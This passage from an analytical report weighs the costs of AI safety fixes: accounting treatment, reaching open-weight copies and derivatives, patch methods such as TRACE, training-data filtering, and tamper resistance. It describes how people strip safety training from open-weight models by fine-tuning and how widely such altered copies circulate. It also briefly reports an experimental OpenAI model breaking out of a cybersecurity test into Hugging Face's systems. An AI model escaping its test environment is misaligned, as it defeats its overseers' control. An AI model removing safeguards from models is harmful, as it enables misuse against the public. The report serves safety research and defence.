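If a developer capitalises the $2 million fix and expects the model to last 20 months, it charges $100,000 a month. If it retires the model after a year, it has charged $1.2 million and has to write off the other $800,000 at once. The developer has paid $2 million either way, so capitalising the fix only changes when the cost reduces its profits. A company that expenses a new $2 million fix every quarter reports the same annual charge as one that spends $8 million a year on maintenance.

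In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides which treatment applies. Software that a company runs itself and offers over the internet generally falls under the rules for internal-use software, which seem to cover a hosted model. Quantify's *ASU 2025-06* explains that under the original 1998 rules, companies expensed the preliminary stage of a project, capitalised the development stage and expensed whatever came after launch. Those stages suited projects that moved in order from design to release, but most software teams now go back and forth between them.

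The FASB removed the stages in a 2025 update. Under the new test, described in KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025), a company starts to capitalise costs once its managers have committed money to the project and the software will probably be finished and used as intended. It stops when the software is substantially complete and ready for use. The update applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies can adopt it earlier.

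The update did not change the treatment of maintenance, which companies must still expense. KPMG also lists "training" as a cost they must expense, but in these rules the word means teaching staff to use the software, not training a model.

The rules have long allowed a company to capitalise an upgrade that lets the software do something new. If the company cannot separate minor upgrades from maintenance at reasonable cost, it expenses both. A safety fix could count as either maintenance or an upgrade. Training a model to stop flattering people looks like maintenance, because it restores behaviour the developer wanted all along. Giving a model the ability to notice signs of danger that build up over several conversations looks more like a new function.

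Even a fix that counts as an enhancement may leave little to capitalise. Under the update, a project does not pass the test while it depends on new or unproven features that the company has not yet proven through coding and testing. A developer often cannot tell whether fine-tuning has worked until it has trained and tested the model, and by then it has spent most of the money. KPMG expects that some companies selling software over the internet will have to expense significant portions of their development costs for similar reasons. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* reports that the FASB also expects less capitalisation of such software, but little change for most other types.

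Different rules cover software that a company sells or licenses to others, including firmware inside a physical product such as a car. The same fine-tuning work could therefore fall under one set of rules if the company hosts the model and another if customers license it and run it themselves. The board considered one set of rules for both but found no consensus. The results may be similar in practice, since KPMG says most companies expense the vast majority of what they spend developing software for sale.

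Ben Wempe, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, said that companies do not record much of their model training work as an asset because "refining an AI model is often like fixing bugs" (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *FASB unveils new rules streamlining internal software accounting for modern development methods*). He was describing AI development in general, not any particular developer's accounts.

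The companies' own figures are better evidence, but not conclusive. Epoch AI includes MiniMax's and Z.ai's research computing in their expenses, which suggests that the two companies expensed it. Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as an expense, and since that line covers more than serving customers, it probably includes at least some training. But a company can expense most of its training and capitalise the rest, so a large expense does not rule out capitalisation. Readers can find which costs a company capitalises, and how long it expects the resulting assets to last, in the accounting-policy notes of its financial statements.

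## Getting a fix to copies and modified versions

A safety fix helps only where someone installs it. FCA US wrote to the owners of its recalled cars and offered a free repair, but more than a year later dealers still had not dealt with 23 percent of the cars. An AI developer may get a fix to a larger share of its model's copies, or to a much smaller one, depending on who holds the weights.

### Three ways for a fix to travel

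| | Car recall | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the fix arrives | The owner drives to a dealer | The developer replaces the weights on its servers | The holder downloads a new file |
| Who decides | Each owner | The developer | Each holder |
| Cost of one more installation | Dealer labour | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the file, more for testing it |
| The old version | Stays in the car until the visit | Stops when the developer turns it off | Works indefinitely |

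Customers who stay on an older version of a hosted model don't get the fix, but the developer can eventually retire that version and force them to upgrade.

The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and hope that people use it. The old file still works, and a company that runs it on its own machines may never hear about the new one. Even if it does, it may have a good reason to wait, since it would have to pay to retest whatever it has built on the model.

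Let B be the harm that a fix would prevent if everyone installed it, and a the share of that harm that occurs on copies whose holders do install it. The fix is worth its one-time cost F when

aB > F.

In the earlier made-up example, a $5 million fix prevented $65 million of harm. Ignoring running costs, the fix would be worth developing for an open-weight model even if a were only 8 percent. If a were 20 percent, the fix would prevent $13 million of harm, and the other $52 million would still occur. Careful holders are probably more likely to install a safety fix and less likely to cause harm without one, so a may be well below the share of copies that get the fix.

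Stolen weights are the extreme case, where *a* is effectively zero. If someone copies the weights of a hosted model, the developer can fix the model on its own servers but not the stolen copy. The corrected weights aren't public, so the thief would have to steal again to get them. A stolen copy also lacks any filter that the developer runs separately from the model, unless the thief took that too.

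### Old versions and derivative models

Most of the data on open-weight models comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of them in 2025. According to theCUBE Research, downloads tend to be concentrated among smaller, older models that companies have already built into their products. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026.

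Many of these downloads have little to do with safety training. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads of models whose size is known, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Some of these small models don't answer questions; all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings.

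Download counts also don't measure use. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, while a company may download a model once and run it for years. The Llama figure shows that demand for old versions continues, but it doesn't show how long a typical copy stays in service.

None of these figures measures the adoption of safety updates, because none shows how many of the copies with a given fault were running a corrected version some months later.

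The figures for derivative models are better. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which is about what that rate would produce.

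Alibaba's own count is much higher, at more than 300,000 derivatives in August, the company claimed (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). The gap may come from how people label their models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, finds derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, so it misses any model without the tag. Alibaba may also have counted models on other sites.

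Many derivatives are quantised copies, which store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces a family of 146 derivatives back to an IBM model. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantised. Quantised copies need the fix too, so somebody has to make new ones from the corrected weights.

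A fix may also have to pass through several developers. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of downloads are of models that have been through at least two rounds of modification. Withdrawing a faulty original doesn't remove the versions derived from it, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) notes that repackaged copies remain on other accounts and sites.

Repair is easier because downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. On Hugging Face, 1.5 percent of model repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads. With nearly 3 million public models on the site, a repair effort could cover almost all downloads by fixing about 44,000 repositories, though that is still a lot of models to repair and test.

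### Why derivatives bring back a cost per unit

When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, it changes the weights:

derivative = original weights + company's change.

If the developer later publishes corrected weights, they don't include the company's change. The company can repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, or it can try to add the correction to the model it already has:

repaired derivative = original weights + company's change + safety patch.

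A patch of this kind is a file of adjustments to the weights. It is quick to add, but the company's change may interfere with it and may also have damaged the original model's safety training.

This damage can happen by accident, as Fraser and colleagues warned. A company might train a model to summarise conversations using examples in which the model always does as it is asked. None of those examples reward refusal, so the training can weaken refusals while improving the summaries. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model complied with.

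| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| School maths problems | 7.6 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| Database queries | 18.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Conversation summaries | 30.9 | 45.2 | 33.9 |

None of this training data was meant to be harmful, yet Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose twentyfold after fine-tuning on conversation summarisation. Fine-tuning on the maths problems weakened safety much less.

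Published derivatives vary even more. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models from Hugging Face on several sets of harmful requests and scored the safety of their answers from 0 to 100. Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored 4.9 points lower on average than Meta's safety-trained version. One of the eight is the raw model from which Meta made that version, not a derivative, and without it the average drop is 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a 14-point drop to a 6-point gain.

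In the Qwen3-1.7B family, four derivatives were slightly safer on average than the original, but they refused far more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose models with good documentation and included some that people had deliberately made less safe, so these averages are weak evidence about derivatives in general. They do show that developers can't assume a derivative will behave like its parent.

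If there are D derivatives and each costs u to repair and test, a repair method with a one-time cost F costs

F + uD

in total. This is the formula for a car recall, with u in place of the dealer's labour. Every modified version may need work of its own, so researchers have tried to make u as small as possible.

### Repair with a single example

Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models by fine-tuning them again on ten repetitions of one example, in which a user asks how to get around system security checks and the model politely refuses.

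The team first deliberately damaged the models with 100 harmful examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests to 95.5 percent, and the repair reduced it to zero. Compliance fell from 98.5 to 16.4 percent for Mistral-7B and from 98.8 to 10.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly lower than before the damage in both cases. The models damaged by ordinary fine-tuning also recovered, and their scores on the tasks they had learned fell by no more than 0.3 points. The repair took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

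Surprisingly, one example is enough. The team's explanation is that different refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same direction, so one good example has most of the effect of a large set. When they analysed the weight adjustments that a safety example produces, 20 of the thousands of available independent directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the total.

The choice of example still matters. After training on a refusal about malware, a badly damaged Llama-2 model still complied with 16.4 percent of harmful requests, while after training on the general refusal about security checks it complied with none. Adding more examples did little to improve safety and made the models worse at their tasks.

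Zhang and colleagues tested general knowledge and conversation as well as safety, and found almost no loss. But they don't list over-refusal among their measures, and a model that has just trained ten times on a refusal might well decline some harmless questions about computer security.

### A patch prepared in advance

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the work to a single preparation stage. It trains one patch for each original model, then adds it unchanged to every derivative of that model.

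The patch has to work on modified versions of the model that don't exist yet, so the team trains it on copies they have deliberately damaged. In each round, they fine-tune a copy of the model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it a little less safe. They then freeze those weights and train the patch so that the damaged model with the patch refuses harmful requests but still does ordinary tasks. Over the rounds, the patch learns to repair light damage, then heavier damage.

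This gradual damage was essential. In one comparison, the damaged model answered safely 10 percent of the time without a patch, 16 percent with a patch trained only on the undamaged model, and 9 percent with a patch trained only on the most damaged version. With the full method, it answered safely 100 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the models had been trained only on harmful data, the patched versions gave safe answers to all the harmful test requests. When they had been trained on a mixture of harmful and useful data, the patched versions gave safe answers at least 94 percent of the time, and their scores on the useful tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores. Unlike the policy patch that Arif and colleagues tested, this one merges into the weights, so it needn't add to the cost of each query.

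The single-example method did much worse in the same tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, it worked perfectly after the model was trained on 100 harmful examples. When the model was trained on 1,000 examples from a different collection, only 13 percent of its answers were safe after the repair. In another test, the method cut the model's accuracy on database queries from 81 to 19 percent.

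Zhang and colleagues had reported that one example was always enough, even after 1,000 harmful ones. The two teams used different harmful data, training settings and test questions, which may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues were also testing a method that competes with their own. Until a third team compares the two, the safest assumption is that one example works in some conditions but not others.

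TRACE has its own limits. Li and colleagues tested only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, leaving ambiguous cases, and the over-refusal that may occur there, to future work. Both models they tested are fairly small, with 8 or 9 billion weights. The patch also learned only one fixed refusal sentence, which would be a poor answer to someone who talks about suicide.

### When the preparation pays off

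Li and colleagues timed both methods on Llama-3.1-8B. TRACE needs 1,244.86 seconds of preparation, then 0.41 seconds for each derivative. The single-example method needs no preparation but takes 14.99 seconds for each derivative. For n derivatives, TRACE takes less time in total when

1,244.86 + 0.41n < 14.99n.

TRACE saves 14.58 seconds per derivative, and 1,244.86 divided by 14.58 is about 85.4, so it comes out ahead from the 86th derivative on.

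| Derivatives repaired | Single example (seconds) | TRACE (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 149.90 | 1,248.96 |
| 85 | 1,274.15 | 1,279.71 |
| 86 | 1,289.14 | 1,280.12 |
| 1,000 | 14,990.00 | 1,654.86 |

This is the same kind of choice as the chip designs in the first section, where spending more on development was worthwhile only at high volume. But the preparation applies to only one original model, so a developer with many models has to repeat it for each. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models. If each of their 170,000 derivatives took as long to fix as Llama did, TRACE would need about 7 days of computing for the whole family, most of it for preparation, and the single-example method would need about 30 days. The average Qwen model has about 370 derivatives, well above the break-even point of 86, but many models must have fewer than 86.

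The calculation counts only computing time, and not all of it, because Li and colleagues excluded the time both methods need to load and save each model. An 8-billion-weight model usually takes about 16 gigabytes, so reading the file could take longer than adding the patch.

The computing cost is also tiny. The team's computer had eight graphics processors. At an assumed $3 an hour for each, repairing 86 derivatives costs between $8 and $9 by either method. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour then spends 15 minutes checking each derivative, the checks cost $2,150. Both methods need those checks, so the break-even point stays the same, but it hardly affects the budget. A developer should choose whichever method repairs models more reliably, especially if that reduces the checking.

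A fast repair method can still leave models giving unsafe answers. An older method called RESTA subtracts a deliberately damaged version of the original model from the safe version and adds the difference to each derivative. It needs 140.25 seconds of preparation and 6.71 seconds per derivative, so TRACE takes less total time only from the 176th derivative onward. But in 11 of Li and colleagues' 12 safety tests, at least half of the answers from models repaired with RESTA were still unsafe.

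### A patch without training

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, designed their Safety Direction Adapter for organisations that download models that other people have modified. The adapter requires no training.

Han and Takahashi gave the original, safety-trained model about 6,000 harmful and harmless requests and recorded the numbers that represented each request inside the model just before it began to answer. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, v, that roughly separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. For a table of weights W, the patch is

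change in W = λ v(vᵀW),

where v has length one and vᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along v. With λ at 0.2, that part becomes 20 percent stronger and the rest stays the same. If a derivative still has a weakened tendency to refuse, the patch amplifies it.

Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single processor for the smallest models. The same patch fits any model derived from the same original, and the user can remove it. The table shows average scores before and after patching. Higher is better in every column, so a lower score for harmless requests means more over-refusal.

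| Derivatives of | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | 50.9 to 59.3 | 56.1 to 59.1 | 30.0 to 27.9 | 7.3 to 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.7 to 68.2 | 60.1 to 69.0 | 26.3 to 24.4 | 22.0 to 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 66.0 to 67.2 | 66.6 to 70.5 | 31.3 to 26.9 | 23.1 to 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 52.7 to 58.3 | 66.6 to 69.6 | 41.1 to 33.5 | 43.0 to 40.5 |

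These gains are far smaller than those reported for the other two methods, but the test was more realistic because third parties had made the derivatives for their own purposes. It also measured over-refusal, which got worse in all four families. The largest model lost more on harmless requests than it gained on harmful ones. On the Llama-3.2-1B models, RESTA matched the average improvement across the four columns and slightly reduced over-refusal.

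Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse overall, which the averages don't show. For one of them, using ordinary instructions instead of the original harmless requests to find the direction turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain, so a better choice of requests might help other models too.

The scores are also uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 percent of them. With a single judge, the safety gain on the smaller models could become a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of the changes as approximate.

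They advise organisations with high safety requirements to test each derivative with and without the patch before releasing it. Their test set for this has about 5,000 questions, so testing one derivative both ways means generating and judging about 10,000 answers. Although the patch is nearly free, this testing keeps u substantial for a careful user.

### Who applies the repair

TRACE is meant for a company that fine-tunes models as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to them. The company can add the patch as the last step of every job, and the customer has no unpatched copy of the weights to keep using. If the company later finds a better patch, it can apply it to every customer model it still stores. It also knows D exactly and can automate much of the testing.

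Even so, the company can't repair every model without side effects. A patch that makes a shop's assistant safer might stop a security firm's model from explaining how an attack works, which may be what the firm paid to fine-tune it for. The company would then have to exempt some customers or handle complaints, and either would add to u.

When the weights are public, the developer can publish a patch as easily as a new model, but can't apply it to other people's copies. Anyone with a modified version has to learn that the patch exists, work out which original model their version came from, add the patch and check the result. Han and Takahashi suggest keeping a library with one patch for each family of models, which would make it easy to identify the original model and add the patch. A bank about to offer a downloaded model to its customers has good reason to do all this, but a hobbyist with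 an old copy on a laptop probably won't bother.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can fix the model for thousands of users by installing one update, much as the developer of a hosted model can. To spread a fix, a developer should probably start with these companies and the makers of the most downloaded derivatives. It still has to persuade each of them to install it, and it has no equivalent of FCA US's quarterly reports to show how many copies remain unfixed.

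## When a fix can be undone on a copy

Anyone with a model's weights can add a safety fix or remove one. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens safety training by accident, but some people remove that training on purpose so that the model will answer requests it used to refuse. Their costs are much like the developer's, with some work to do once and almost no cost to copy the altered file after that.

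### One removal, many users

A driver who reversed Chrysler's software update would have changed one car. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one alteration to an open-weight model can reach many people. Their guide, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides potential misusers into four groups, ranging from ordinary users, who don't modify the weights, to organisations with resources like a developer's own. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the altered model for them to download.

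Safety fine-tuning only has to be removed from a copy once, so the cost per person is the cost of removal divided by the number of people who use the altered copy. If removal costs $10,000 and 10,000 people use the copy, that is $1 each. If the developer makes removal ten times more expensive, hardly anyone will pay $100,000 alone, but only one person has to, and the cost is still only $10 per user.

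The developer can't recall the original model either, and popular models spread quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

One alteration may also undo several fixes at once. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Anthropic tested a leading open-weight model in September 2026 and that, without its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. A developer that had spent years teaching a model to refuse different kinds of dangerous request could lose most of that work on the altered copy. Fixes for other faults, such as flattery, might survive, since someone who wants a model to stop refusing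 has no particular reason to change those behaviors.

### Who keeps the benefit

Amortisation assumes that each unit keeps the benefit it was charged for. That is a safe assumption for new software in cars, because nearly all owners will keep it. Let q be the share of a model's use that moves to altered copies. The one-time cost F is then spread over the remaining use, so the cost per protected query is

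F / ((1 − q)N),

where N is the total number of queries. If q is 5 percent, this cost rises by only about 5 percent.

The harm is unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people whose requests the original model refuses have the most reason to switch. A small share of use could therefore account for most of the harm. Let x be the share of the preventable harm that occurs on altered copies. If the fix would have prevented harm worth B on a model that nobody could alter, it now prevents (1 − x)B. The table again uses the made-up fix that costs $5 million and prevents $65 million of harm, with q at 5 percent throughout.

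| Share of harm on altered copies | Harm prevented | Cost of the fix per dollar of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65m | 8 cents |
| 30% | $45.5m | 11 cents |
| 70% | $19.5m | 26 cents |
| 95% | $3.25m | $1.54 |

The cost per protected query is the same in every row, so a developer tracking only that figure would miss the problem. Above about 92 percent, the fix costs more than the harm it prevents.

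Nobody knows the real value of x, and it must depend heavily on the fault. When a chatbot responds badly to someone with delusions, the user is the victim and has no reason to look for an altered copy, so a fix for that fault should keep most of its value even if altered copies are easy to find. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is trying to get the harmful answer, and will probably switch to an altered copy if switching is easy.

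### Counting altered models

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, counts over 6,000 models with one such label, up from about 600 in 2024. According to the story, removal used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. The tenfold rise probably overstates the growth in altered models, because researchers published the work behind that label only in 2024 and people needed time to start using it.

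The 6,500 tagged models are about 0.2 percent of the nearly 3 million public models on the site. Their share of use could be higher or lower, because one popular file can have more users than a thousand obscure ones, and several files may be the same altered model packaged for different computers. Uploaders also choose the tags themselves. One uploader says that an altered model still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests, and other people may have altered a model without tagging or publishing it.

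Even a count of users would not measure the harm these models cause. The developer of one removal tool told Transformer that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes him as saying that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who worries about the free distribution of these models, agrees that they help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

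Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily break that rule, since it may not have been altered for any of those purposes. In early October the site took down one model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations, but others marketed in a similar way were still up in November. Removing a file makes it harder to find, which probably puts off some casual users.

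### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge by removing the relevant text from the training data. Anyone who wants the model to have the knowledge then has to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In the first stage of their filter, a program searched each document for terms on a list, and more than 90 percent of documents passed. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a small AI classifier, which judged whether to keep them. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged in the first stage, about 8 percent of the total. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch,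 some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

The filtered models knew much less about the target subject than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

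Filtering cost only about $8,600, assuming $3 an hour for each of the 80 graphics processors it ran on for a day and a half. The classifier used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

Undoing the fix may not cost much more. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien's team think good training text is a more serious obstacle, since the research collection they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But a collection of text is as easy to copy as a set of weights, so here too one person could pay for something many others use. O'Brien's team chose not to release the documents they had filtered out.

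### Newer forms of filtering

Removing a whole document because of one paragraph wastes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, so an article about farming could lose its few words on disease and keep the rest. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was a 30th. The token-filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores did not noticeably fall in subjects outside biology and medicine.

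A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

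Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) also used some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one that raised the model's loss on these documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

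| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then knowledge suppressed after training | Documents filtered, with reverse steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model tested, the reverse steps made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering documents alone did. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the biggest open-weight models have about a thousand times as many weights as any in this experiment.

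Every method eventually failed, though, after at most 2.09 million tokens, which is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* held out against 300 million tokens, but the two studies used different tests. O'Brien's team asked exam-style questions about a narrower subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text and looked for the fastest attack on each model. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

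### What filtering cannot fix

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a second safeguard after training made the filtered models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood every attack.

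Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien's team tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that these models did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude, or try to help with a harmful request, without any special knowledge. Filtering would have done little to prevent the faults OpenAI corrected in October 2025, because a model doesn't need rare facts to reply badly to a suicidal user.

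Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, so removing it can make a model less useful to everyone, including the great majority who would never have misused it. A model that knows no medicine can't help a nurse with medical questions. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering training data can limit skills such as hacking, which defenders need as well as attackers.

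Results also depend on how a developer filters text. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and complain that developers often don't publish how much text they removed. Some developers have only started filtering. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexually explicit content, but leaves detection designed for individual harms to future work.

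### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach keeps the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safety training harder to remove. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to alter the model and adjusts the weights so that the safe behaviour survives. Li and colleagues trained their repair patch on damaged copies for a similar reason, but here the developer builds the protection into the model before release.

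So far, these methods have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences of this kind held for only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

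In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had specially hardened. They ran 40 trials of each of nine kinds of alteration on every model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer, and counted an alteration only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10 percent. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 after its worst alteration.

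Without the limit on lost ability, some altered models scored as even more harmful, but they may have been too damaged to give anyone much practical help. A defence that can be removed could therefore still be useful if removing it ruined the model, but removal did not ruin any of the five hardened models.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a newer method, "immunization", which also slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Under the strongest attacks, it did about as well as two older defences, and stronger protection lowered the model's overall performance. These defences all raise R. That should deter people who would have to undo the fix themselves, but it helps much less once somebody has published an altered copy.

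### Paying before anyone finds a fault

Focused NRE is a late expense, like the recall software FCA US wrote after finding the bad crimps. A developer that filters training text, by contrast, pays before the model exists, so it has to predict which knowledge will be dangerous, and it can't apply the method to a model people already use. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models stayed safest after later, harmless fine-tuning when safety measures had been part of training from the start, so even waiting until halfway through may lose some of the benefit.

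Mistakes are expensive at this stage. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter did not work, and may have to start again. Suppose training costs $100 million and filtering costs $830,000, in the same proportion as in *Deep Ignorance*. If there is a 5 percent chance of having to do both again, the expected cost of filtering is

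$0.83 million + 0.05 × $100.83 million = $5.9 million.

Most of that cost is the risk of having to retrain the model. Rather than retrain, a developer would often release the model with other safeguards or keep it hosted, and improve the filter for the next model. The developer can reuse the word list and classifier for later models, so the first filter may well be the most expensive.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can repeat the model's safety training. Filtering, however, requires access to the original training process and large amounts of data and computing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Only the original developer is likely to have all of these.

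Developers can keep the ability to fix a model a little longer by releasing it in stages. With one of its 2026 models, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. Until then, any fault that was found was as easy to correct as in a hosted model. But people had published altered versions by October, since a staged release doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are public.

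### How much risk an altered copy adds

Most people who download a model want it to write software or summarise documents, and don't want to remove its safeguards. Some of those who do want an unrestricted model have legitimate reasons. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

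Some of the harm done with altered copies might have happened anyway, because a criminal could have used another model, a search engine or an existing hacking tool. A decision to release a model should depend on the added risk, which is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. In the example above, if 70 percent of the $65 million of harm is done with altered copies, that harm comes to $45.5 million. If four-fifths of it would have happened anyway, the altered copies add only $9.1 million. Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would have prevented no more than $9.1 million of the harm done with altered copies, so the fix was never worth the full $65 million.

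Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. This argument is persuasive for a model that is no better than those already on the internet, but weaker for one that can do something new, because malicious people would have no equivalent tool to use instead. Tse and colleagues accordingly recommend light checks for models well behind the best closed ones and the most intensive testing for any that exceed them. They also cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more when the model is larger.

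Large size offers some protection for now. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, but they are less capable and easier to replace.

The comparison with existing tools has its own weakness because those tools keep improving. Suppose each new model adds 5 percent to the risk from those before it. Each increase looks minor, but after 15 releases the total risk has doubled. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend. They also say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have, so in most cases nobody has measured the added risk that the two sides are arguing about.

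## Who pays for the fix and who benefits

FCA US had to repair its recalled cars regardless of the cost, so it kept all the money that the software saved. An AI developer that corrects a model may pay for the whole fix while most of the benefit goes to others, including customers of rival companies and people who have never used the model.

### Why a carmaker pays for its own defects

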